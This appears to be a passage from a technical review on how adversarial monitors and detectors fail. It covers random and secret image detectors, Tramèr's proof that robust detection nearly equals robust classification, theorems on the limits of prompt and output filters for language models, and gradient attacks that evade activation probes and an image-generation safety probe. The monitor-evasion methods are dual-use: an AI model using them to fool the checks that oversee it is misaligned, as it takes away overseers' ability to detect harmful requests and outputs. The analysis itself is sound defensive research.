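Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that an attacker facing a random defense can resubmit the same image, which may get through on a later attempt. Resubmitting doesn't help against a fixed monitor, which gives the same image the same result every time. If a random monitor independently flags an image with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it flags all N attempts is pᴺ. With p = 0.95 and N = 20, this is about 36%, so the image has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

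Their argument assumes that each attempt takes little effort and carries no risk. If an operator blocks the attacker after the first flag, the attacker in this example has only a 5% chance of success.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether the robustness of three random defences depended on randomness, by fixing the random seed so that every image received the same noise. The first defence takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, usually 100. Its fixed and random versions were about equally robust once they used five copies. The second, an energy-based defence, adds noise and then moves the image towards more typical ones. It performed almost identically either way. The third uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with a fixed seed and 88% with random noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the random version.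 Most of the protection came from voting or cleaning up the image, though some variation in the noise clearly helped the third defence against the attack they used.

There is also a theoretical argument for randomness. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a game and show that a random classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their random classifier kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to replace a robust random classifier with a deterministic one that takes a majority vote over random values drawn in advance.

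These results are compatible, because voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a randomized classifier labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, a vote over many draws will almost always be right. If it is correct 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the vote will usually be wrong, while a single draw has a 40% chance of being right. Randomness can therefore help against an attacker with one attempt, but the advantage shrinks with each retry.

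Adding randomness may also reduce accuracy on normal images. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes this as the main limitation of random defences, though its own method made the drop in accuracy smaller.

### Secret monitors and transfer attacks

An attacker can still try a transfer attack on a secret monitor, using images made to fool a substitute. This can work because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes.

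To test whether secrecy helps, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half. The defender trained on one half, and the attacker used the same method on the other. The attacker had full access to their own model but not to the defender's. For the detector that reads hidden layers, the attacker also had the defender's classifier, so only the detector was secret.

| Target | Success of transferred images | Success after a further increase in the change |
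|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 98% | – |
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | 98% | – |
| Network reading hidden layers | 84% | 98%, with 28% more change |
| Dropout uncertainty (MNIST) | 90% | 98%, with 15% more change |

Attacks on the retrained classifier needed changes only 4% larger than attacks on the undefended one, so keeping this detector secret added almost no protection. An attacker with 5% of the training data evaded the kernel density detector with changes no larger than those of a fully informed attacker.

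Keeping the classifier secret made more difference. The images transferred to the undefended classifier had an average change of 5.1, compared with about 2 when the attacker had the network. Carlini and Wagner thought people could begin to notice changes of 3.8 on MNIST, so many of the transferred images probably looked altered.

Tramèr and colleagues describe transfer attacks as "often weak" in practice and write that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time. Two networks with the same architecture can develop quite different internal representations if they start training from different random weights. The conflict with Carlini and Wagner's results is smaller than it seems, because Carlini and Wagner could increase the change to the images until they transferred. An attacker with a fixed limit on the change may not be able to do this.

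Transfer attacks are also a poor test of a defence because they are weak. Xiao and colleagues tried one on the k-winners-take-all network that had no adversarial training, and the network remained 62.6% accurate. The later attack on the network itself reduced its accuracy to zero.

Honeypots made transfer especially difficult. Shan and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier from before they added the honeypots, and no more than 3% of the images made with it worked on the protected model. When the attacker removed the honeypots from a copy of the protected model and attacked that copy, at most 6.7% of the images worked. When the attacker trained a substitute on the protected model's outputs, the substitute learned the honeypots too, and the detector caught over 95% of the images made with it.

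Keeping the honeypot's signature secret didn't protect the basic detector, because an attacker who has the model can estimate the signature from it. Carlini attacked many images and estimated the signature from what the resulting activations had in common. The estimate was good enough to defeat the detector.

### When secrecy and query limits still help

Evasion is easier when the monitor is differentiable, but an attacker can succeed even when it isn't. The attacker can use an approximate gradient, estimate the gradient from outputs, or reuse adversarial images made against another model. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks that use only the final label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

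Query limits matter when the attacker has no copy of the system. Estimating a CIFAR-10 gradient one colour value at a time takes two queries for each of 3,072 values, or 6,144 per step. A hundred steps would take 614,400 queries, or about 20 months at 1,000 queries a day. Attackers can use rougher estimates that need fewer queries, but a low limit could still make many attacks impractical. Hiding the score and blocking accounts after a flag would make the search harder still. Randomness also helps, because it makes each answer less informative. Lucas and colleagues, who advise against randomness in white-box defences, accept that it increases robustness to query-based attacks. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that adding randomness to feature squeezing made it more robust against attackers with partial knowledge.

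Secrecy helps most when an attacker cannot build a close substitute and the perturbation budget is too small for adversarial images made on a poor substitute to transfer. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep the model's weights secret, but think a convincing test should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training method and the ability to make queries. A defender who keeps the monitor secret but releases the classifier loses much of this protection, because the attacker can compute the classifier's gradients and activations at no risk and only needs to approximate the monitor.

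## Is detecting an attack easier in principle than resisting it?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked images is almost as hard as classifying them correctly if computing time doesn't matter. Researchers had turned to detectors because detection seemed easier. But anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within some distance can turn it into a classifier that withstands every attack within half that distance. The proof concerns whether evasive images exist, so it applies however well the defender hides the monitor or its gradient.

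### Robust risk with and without rejection

Tramèr treats the classifier and its monitor as a single function f. Given an image, f either returns a class or rejects the image, which it does when the monitor's score is above the threshold. Let x be a normal image with true class y, and let d be a distance between images. The theorem uses three error rates:

- The *risk* is the share of normal images for which f does anything other than return y. Rejecting a normal image counts as an error.
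- The *robust risk* at distance ε is for classifiers that cannot reject. It is the share of normal images x for which some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε gets a class other than y.
- The *robust risk with detection* at distance ε is the share of normal images x for which f fails on x itself, or for which some x′ within ε gets a wrong class. Rejecting an altered image is not an error.

Robust accuracy is one minus the corresponding robust risk. A detector can't achieve high robust accuracy by rejecting everything, because it would then fail on every normal image.

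### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem states that one can build from it a classifier with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given an image x̂ that an attacker may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a class, return that class.
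2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class of that image.
3. If no such image exists, return a random class.

Suppose the detector withstands changes of up to 8/255, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 moves one colour value of a truck image from 120 to 124. The classifier searches values from 120 to 128, a range that includes the original value and stays within 8 of it.

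The proof supposes that the new classifier gets x̂ wrong, where x̂ is within ε/2 of a normal image x. There are three ways this can happen:

- The detector gave x̂ a wrong class. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector was not robust on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted image x′ with a wrong class. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. An attacker could have used x′ against the detector, so again it was not robust on x.
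- The search found no accepted image. But x itself is within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector must reject x, which counts as an error.

Whenever the classifier fails at distance ε/2, the detector has therefore already failed on the same image at distance ε.

The search makes this classifier impractical. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to nine possible settings, so there can be 9³⁰⁷² candidates. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted images. However, the construction needs no retraining or extra data, which matters for how Tramèr interprets the result.

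### From a classifier to a detector

The theorem also has a converse. A classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector by rejecting any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. The resulting detector has risk at most β, and robust risk with detection at most β at distance ε.

To see why, suppose this detector accepts an altered image x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong class. The detector accepts x̂ only if the classifier gives that same class to everything within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so it also gets the wrong class, and the classifier fails on x at distance ε/2. Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but this step needs a midpoint, which exists when distance is Euclidean or is the largest change to any colour value, but not for every metric.

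Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If 000 arrives as 010, the receiver can detect the error and correct it to 000, the nearest valid message. If two bits change and 011 arrives, the receiver still detects an error but wrongly corrects it to 111, which is now the nearest valid message. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's construction, normal images correspond to valid messages, and searching for a nearby accepted image corresponds to correcting the error.

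Halving the attack budget can make a network much more accurate under attack. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that was 49.12% accurate under attack at 8/255 and 68.88% accurate at 4/255. If we take those figures at face value, the ideal detector built from this network would have 68.88% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost 20 points more than the network alone. But it would accept and correctly classify only 68.88% of normal images, compared with 84.59% for the network, because it would reject many that lie near a decision boundary.

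### Checking published claims

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. For example, a claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that there is a classifier, though an extremely slow one, with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier in 2022 achieved about 79% at that distance without extra training data, so the claim about the detector deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have beaten that record by 11 points.

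Classifiers have improved since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% at 8/255 by training a larger network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Amini and colleagues raised this to 75.28%, still the record in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, by replacing activations close to their average with the average. Replacing activations this way also masks gradients, which is a reason for caution, but an attack that Amini and colleagues adapted to it lowered a small network's accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

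At 4/255, the record model's accuracy must be between 75.28%, its accuracy at 8/255, and 93.63%, its accuracy on normal images. The lower bound holds only if the attack used to measure it was reliable. For the small network above, halving the budget recovered about 56% of the accuracy lost to the attack. If the same were true of the record model, it would score roughly 85% at 4/255. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would then still imply a new record, but a much less surprising one than in 2022.

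Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave no robust risk, he used the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error rate on normal images as an upper bound. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and others had a false positive rate of 20% on CIFAR-10 and missed at most 19% of attacks, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of normal images. These add up to 44%, so its robust accuracy should be at least 56%. The table shows seven of the comparisons, including those for detectors by Miller and others and by Li and others, both from 2019.

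| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy implied at half the budget | Best known classifier there in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean) | 99% | 72% |
| Miller and others | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and others | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (Euclidean) | 56% | 10% |
| Li and others | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | 67% | 54% |
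| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any known one. Tramèr describes the difference as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of the 12. The exception is Yu and colleagues' detector, which implies 7% robust accuracy, compared with 5% for the best known classifier. Some of the claims still look implausible. Li and others' result implies 80% robust accuracy at a distance of 13/255, whereas the best known classifier achieves 75.28% at the smaller distance of 8/255.

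The check can be unfair to designers who, like Xu and colleagues, never claimed to withstand every attack. Many designers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr used those results as an approximation of the worst case. In such cases, the comparison shows how far worst-case robustness can fall below the detection rate on standard attacks.

Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two detectors that passed. Its results on ordinary attacks would have implied about 95% robust accuracy, well above the record of 79%. The 66% figure presumably comes from their tests against an attacker who knew about the defence. The later mimicry attack evaded this detector every time, so a claim can be low enough to pass the check and still be false.

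### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image, so a stronger attack can't overturn its results. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and others with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and others. The classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. The detector thus tolerated about twice as large a change for nearly the same accuracy, as expected from the theorem.

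This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the theorem matters in practice, because unlimited computing power would clearly help with certification. A defender could test an adversarially trained classifier on every possible image within the allowed perturbation and certify far more than current methods can. Tramèr makes this point himself.

### How much the theorem rules out

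The theorem shows that a robust detector would imply a robust but slow classifier. Nobody has proved that such a classifier is impossible, so the theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors. Most researchers assume that robust classifiers exist, because people seem to recognise slightly altered photographs without difficulty.

The plausibility check therefore also depends on the assumption that extra computing time when classifying an image would not make robustness much easier to achieve. Tramèr supports this mainly with evidence that data is the limiting factor. Researchers had proved that, for one artificial classification task, greater robustness requires more training examples regardless of computing power. Adversarial training had also reached 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that the difficulty is generalising to new ones. But the distinction between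 data and computing has become less clear, because Bartoldson and colleagues used computing power to generate most of their training images.

The theorem ignores computing time, so only some earlier results about classifiers carry over to detectors. If no classifier for a task can be both accurate and robust at distance ε, then no detector can be both at 2ε. But a proof that robust classifiers are hard to compute does not show that robust detectors are too, because the classifier in Tramèr's construction is hard to compute.

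The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives adversarial patches as a case where this fails. If an attacker can repaint one small square anywhere in an image, two such changes in opposite corners don't add up to one larger square. Robust risk concerns the worst image within the budget, so the theorem has little bearing on how well a monitor works against attackers who cannot find that image.

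Robust accuracy also means less at larger budgets, because attacks can change what an image appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the attacked images that fooled their best network. From these labels they estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of all the attacked test images, because some attacks at 8/255 had made the image ambiguous or made it clearly look like another class. A detector can do better on such images by rejecting them. But by Tramèr's theorem, a detector with well over 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply that some classifier beats this human estimate at 8/255.

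### When rejection has a cost

Tramèr's definition lets a detector reject an image after any change, however small. A self-driving car that rejected every slightly dirty road sign could score well under this definition. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found an extreme example, an MNIST detector that had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection against changes of up to 0.4 of the pixel range. For 99.3% of test images, it would reject some version changed by no more than 0.02 of that range.

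They therefore count rejection as an error when the change is smaller than a fraction a of the budget. Their theorem covers classification into two classes. It starts from an ordinary classifier and rejects every image within a distance rε of its decision boundary. The robust risk of the result is no greater than that of the original classifier at distance

ε′ = max( (a + r)ε, (1 − r)ε )

With a = 0 and r = 1/2, ε′ is ε/2, which is Tramèr's converse. For other values of a, the best choice is r = (1 − a)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + a)ε/2. If a detector with a budget of 8/255 must correctly classify every change up to 4/255, then a is 1/2, and the underlying classifier has to be robust at 6/255 instead of the 4/255 needed when a = 0. The advantage of rejection shrinks as a grows and disappears at a = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that for some simple data distributions no detector can do better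 than this bound.

Chen and colleagues also built a practical version, which runs ten steps of PGD on each incoming image and rejects the image if the prediction changes within about 1.4/255. This is nearly the opposite of Yu and colleagues' second test, which rejected images too far from a boundary. The difference makes sense because Chen and colleagues start from adversarially trained networks, whose normal images should lie farther from boundaries.

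With thresholds set to reject about 5% of correctly classified normal images, their best CIFAR-10 detector had 57.1% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, under a set of attacks adapted to it. Rejecting images on which a similarly trained network had low confidence gave 50.0%. The theorem implies that the detector could be converted into a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. Existing classifiers already exceed that, so the gain is plausible, though far smaller than those many earlier detectors seemed to offer.

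### Theories that count computing time

In a later paper, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compare detection with mitigation when attackers and defenders have limited computing power. Mitigation means giving a good answer despite the attack. They prove that the two are equivalent for classification. They also construct a generative task, a type of task where many different outputs may be correct, in which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

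This construction assumes that several cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short proofs that anyone can verify without learning the underlying secret, and signatures that nobody can forge. Cryptographers take these tools seriously, but a task built from them may have little in common with writing an email or summarising a document.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), an October 2026 revision of that paper, studies attacks that fool every defender in a class. It shows that if the attacker's computing budget is roughly the square of the defender's, every learnable classification task has either such an attack or a successful defence. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) included a third possibility, a watermark that nobody can remove from a model. The 2024 paper also proved that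 a defence exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, when the task has bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a family of classifiers is.

Gluch and colleagues' revision also weakens the case for Tramèr's assumption that more computation wouldn't make image classifiers robust. Under similar cryptographic assumptions, they prove that a defence that does extra computation after seeing an input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Tramèr's slow classifier also does its extra computation after seeing the input. The result comes from their analysis of generative tasks, so it doesn't show that more computation would make image classifiers robust.

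Detection can also be easier than learning when the attacker has tampered with the model instead of the input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers small decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a particular answer 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore lie deep in the tree, and the defender can catch it by rejecting any input that requires too many questions. This takes much less time than learning the tree from examples. The proof relies on uniformly distributed inputs and the simple structure of trees, and neither condition holds for neural networks that process photographs.

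Repairing a corrupted model can be as hard as learning the correct function from scratch. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that if the correct function has no structure, a defender who can only query the corrupted model gains no advantage over learning from random examples.

### Filters on prompts and outputs

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that inspect a language model's prompts or outputs from outside the model. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can solve a puzzle and find a harmful instruction in it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

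The theorem requires that harmless prompts vary a great deal and that the filter not have the model's weights when it runs. Ball and colleagues also prove versions with other assumptions:

| What the filter checks | Computing time allowed | Relation between attacker and model | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model's | No shared key | Time-lock puzzles |
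| Prompts | Any polynomial amount | Shared secret key | Functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Prompts | Any polynomial amount | Attacker uses the model's public key | Public-key encryption |
| Outputs | Polynomial, and possibly more than the model's | The model itself produces the harmful output | Time-lock puzzles |

The last case also uses a standard of harm constructed for the theorem, and neither the model nor the filter can check outputs against it directly. If harmful outputs were easy to recognise, a filter could block them.

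Each theorem shows that some model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct are contrived, but argue that vulnerabilities which look artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Their argument is a good reason not to treat an external filter as a guarantee, but we can't infer from it how often filters on current models will fail.

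The theorems for prompts don't directly cover a monitor that reads the model's activations. An external filter fails in the main theorem because it has too little compute to solve the puzzle. An activation monitor, however, can use the results of computation the model has already done, so it might detect the harmful instruction after the model has recovered it, provided the instruction leaves a recognisable trace in the activations.

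## Do activation probes on language models share the weakness?

An activation probe's score is at least as easy to differentiate as that of any image detector described above, so probes meet the first premise of the general argument. The second premise, that an evasive input exists within the attacker's reach, is much harder to check for text inputs. An attacker who types a prompt controls the activations only indirectly, and the prompt must still make the model do what its operator meant to prevent.

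### From token scores to one score

A linear probe gives each token a score based on its activation h:

s = v·h + b

Here v is a learned direction and b is a constant. For an invented activation with three entries, h = (2, 1, −1), and a probe with v = (1, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the score is 2 + 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the score is calculated the same way.

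A text has many tokens, so the designer also needs a rule for pooling their scores. Suppose the six tokens of a prompt score 0, 0, 5, 1, 0 and 0.

| Pooling rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0 |
| Mean of all tokens | 1.0 |
| Highest mean of any two neighbouring tokens | 3.0 |
| Softmax average, which gives higher-scoring tokens more weight | 4.8 |
| Highest token | 5.0 |

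An attention probe instead uses a second learned direction to weight each token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B, using probes built to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The attention, softmax and mean rules did best, and reading only the last token did consistently badly.

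The choice matters most for long texts, where a mean can dilute a short harmful passage too much for the probe to detect it. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, some containing a request for help with a cyberattack.

| Probe | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
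| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest token for each of 20 learned directions | 0.0% | 82.1% |

All of these rules give an attacker a usable gradient. With mean pooling over n tokens, the gradient of the score with respect to each token's activation is v/n for any text, so it never flattens out. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) notes that softmax pooling stays differentiable while emphasising the highest-scoring tokens. Taking the maximum sends the whole gradient to one token, which makes the attacker's search less smooth but doesn't block it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a probe that, instead of using a single direction, compares the activation's angle to the average positive example with its angle to the average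 negative one. That score is also differentiable.

### What changes when the input is text

Backpropagation can carry the probe's gradient through the model's layers to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. The gradient may indicate that an embedding should move slightly in some direction, but tokens, unlike the pixels of an image, can't be adjusted slightly. The attacker can only swap one token for another, and there may be no token in that direction. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose a sequence of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

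In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated that attacks on text then took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. They also argued that limiting how much the attacker can change the input makes little sense for a chatbot. An image attacker keeps the change small so that people don't notice it, but often nobody checks a chatbot's prompts, so the attacker can rewrite everything, up to the maximum length the model accepts. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead.

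Text also has no obvious small distance within which every change is harmless. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that a reader can see any changed word or character, and adding "not" can reverse an instruction. The text attacker therefore has more freedom than the image attacker in one respect but less in another, because the harmful content must survive the rewriting, just as a malicious PDF must still contain a working exploit. If the model needs the activations that the probe reads to produce the harmful answer, lowering the score will tend to remove the harm as well, but if the probe reads something that merely accompanies harmful requests, the attacker can remove it and still get the harmful answer.

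Researchers have found that inputs optimised against latent-space defences can get past them, and McKenzie and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on a single probe for critical decisions.

Probes also miss harmful text that nobody has optimised against them. Kramár and colleagues had another model disguise their short attack prompts, without any feedback from the probes, and used an automated grader to check that the responses were still harmful. The probe they selected for further study missed 8.6% of the original prompts and 42.5% of the disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which monitored text instead of activations, did better than this probe on the disguised prompts but still missed 20.7% and 33.9% respectively. Another probe missed only 3.9%, but it also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their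 improvements do little against adaptive attacks.

McKenzie and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 on realistic conversations, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. In a test on roughly a hundred difficult prompts they wrote by hand, the probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once they deleted "emergency". The probe had evidently learned to respond partly to words that often appear in serious situations. This signal resembles the blank borders of the MNIST digits, which separated normal images from attacked ones but had little to do with what fooled the classifier.

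### Changes made directly to activations

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) examines what such probes measure and distinguishes recognising a harmful request from predicting an unsafe answer. In one example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic description of violence and the model declines. One probe correctly gives the request a harmfulness score of 0.998, and another correctly gives the coming response an unsafety score of 0.069.

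Their robustness test used an older set of probes. The score was the predicted probability that the request was harmful minus the predicted probability that the model would refuse it, so a high score suggested that the model was about to comply with a harmful request. They tested three instruction-tuned models with three random seeds each and a fourth model with one seed, for ten settings in total. In each setting, they ran 20 steps of PGD on the activations that the probes read. The smallest limit on the change to each token's activation vector was a tenth of that vector's length.

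| Model | Settings | AUROC before | AUROC after, at a limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 0.57 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.39–0.43 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.000 |

At the smaller limit of 0.1, AUROC was already between 0.000 and 0.002. The text of the responses stayed the same because the changes went only to the probes, not back into the model.

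An AUROC near zero means that the attack reversed the ranking, so unsafe items almost always score below safe ones. If the attack had made the scores unrelated to whether an item was unsafe, AUROC would be about 0.5. Someone who knew that every item had been through the attack could flip the sign of the score and separate the two groups almost perfectly.

A real defender can't flip the sign, because most inputs are ordinary and flipping it would ruin their ranking. A complete reversal also overstates what a real attacker could do, because Li and colleagues chose each change according to the item's label, which would raise safe items' scores as well as lower unsafe ones'. An outside attacker controls only their own inputs, so judging the damage they could do would require knowing the share of unsafe items that fall below a fixed threshold when safe items are unchanged.

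The result is also limited because, in six of the ten settings, the score ranked this set of items worse than guessing before the attack began, so there was no useful detection to lose. One of those Qwen3 settings had reached an AUROC of 0.923 in the study's main comparison, which combined its probes differently. The experiment does show how easily someone with direct access can change the scores.

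This is unsurprising because a change can be small compared with the whole activation but very large compared with the activation's component along v, the only part that affects a linear probe's score. The smallest change that lowers the score by c has length c/‖v‖ and points in the opposite direction to v. Each activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and a random vector of that size typically has less than 2% of its length along any one direction. Real activations aren't random, but if harmful and harmless texts differ along v by a similar amount, a change along v equal to 10% of the activation's length can be several times larger than that difference.

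The strength of the attack mattered here, as it did for images. An earlier ten-step attack lowered AUROC by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all the study's scenarios, compared with 50.6 points for the 20-step attack. The two tests also differed in budget and scope, so the number of steps doesn't explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues switched to the stronger attack after they had set their protocol, and they report the change.

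In six settings, Li and colleagues had a second type of probe on the same layer. Changes made to fool the first probe, which scored harmfulness, also lowered the second probe's AUROC by 27 to 50 points. This suggests that keeping a probe's weights secret might offer little protection if an attacker can train another probe on the same layer, although they did not test attacks on private probes.

They state that their attack changed activations directly, not through text. The attacker therefore didn't have to find a prompt that produces the altered activations, and there may not be one. The model's answer also never depended on the altered copy, so the attacker didn't have to make sure the altered activations still led to a harmful answer. In the earlier linear illustration, this attacker has to deal with the monitor's direction v but not with a classifier direction w. Someone who types a prompt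 has to evade the monitor and get a harmful answer with the same text.

Whether those two goals conflict depends on whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Li and colleagues used three methods to measure how such directions affect behaviour in four models. Two closely related methods agreed moderately well, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.80, but neither agreed with the third on any model, so the question is still open for these probes.

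Li and colleagues also built a newer linear probe that reads only the end of the prompt. It predicted whether Llama's response would be unsafe with an AUROC of 0.983, and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it wasn't merely recognising bad requests. They built it after finding that item numbers in their older test prompts were correlated with the labels, which could have given the answers away. They did not attack the newer probe, so the near-zero results apply only to the older scores.

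### A probe inside an image generator

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Han and Lee report that a safety probe held up under adaptive attacks. They use Stable Diffusion, a family of models that start from random noise and remove it step by step, working in a compressed version of the image called a latent. Every few steps, the probe, a small network, estimates from the latent how unsafe the finished image will be. Han and Lee trained it to reproduce the combined score of two existing image checkers. A second network uses the probe's score to steer the remaining steps away from unsafe content.

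Three attacks on the system used projected gradient descent (PGD) to change the latent partway through generation, each with a different objective. The first optimised only for an unsafe final image. The second also optimised for low probe scores. The third optimised against the whole system, including the steering.

| Attack | AUROC of the probe | Unsafe cases missed | Final images judged unsafe |
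|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 4% | – |
| Aimed at the image only | 0.91 | 9% | 28% |
| Aimed at the image and the probe | 0.87 | 13% | 31% |
| Aimed at the whole system | 0.83 | 17% | 35% |

An AUROC of 0.83 means that the probe still ranks an unsafe case above a safe one about five times in six, which is far from a reversed ranking. The steering also helped. In a separate test of the first kind of attack, at least 60% of the images from the unprotected model were unsafe. But "robust" is too strong a word for the probe, because the share of missed cases quadrupled and each better-informed attack did more damage than the last.

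The size of the allowed change probably explains much of the contrast with Li and colleagues' near-zero results. Han and Lee limited the change to a Euclidean distance of 0.1. A Stable Diffusion v1.5 latent at the standard image size has 16,384 entries, and its length is around 128 while it is still mostly noise. If Han and Lee measured the distance on that scale, the attacker could change the latent by less than 0.1% of its length, compared with at least 10% for the activations in the language models.

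Their attacker also had to produce an unsafe image from the same latent that the probe was reading, which ties the probe's signal more closely to the harm than in Li and colleagues' test, where the response could not change. The probe also had more chances to detect the problem, because the attacker changed the latent once and the probe kept checking it at later steps.

The search may have been weak. The second attack ran for 20 steps and used a weighted sum of the image's unsafe score and the probe's scores. Attacks using similar sums failed against several image detectors even though evasive images existed. Han and Lee leave open how the probe would do against other adaptive attacks. Running the same attacks with gradually larger budgets would show whether the number of missed cases levels off or keeps rising.

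### Perplexity filters

Some monitors for language models use output statistics, as the early image detectors did. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds a text of n tokens:

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their perplexity is about 5.6. If someone replaces the last token with gibberish that has a probability of 0.00001, perplexity rises to about 56. Automated attacks on language models in 2023 typically produced gibberish, so a filter could look for prompts with unusually high perplexity.

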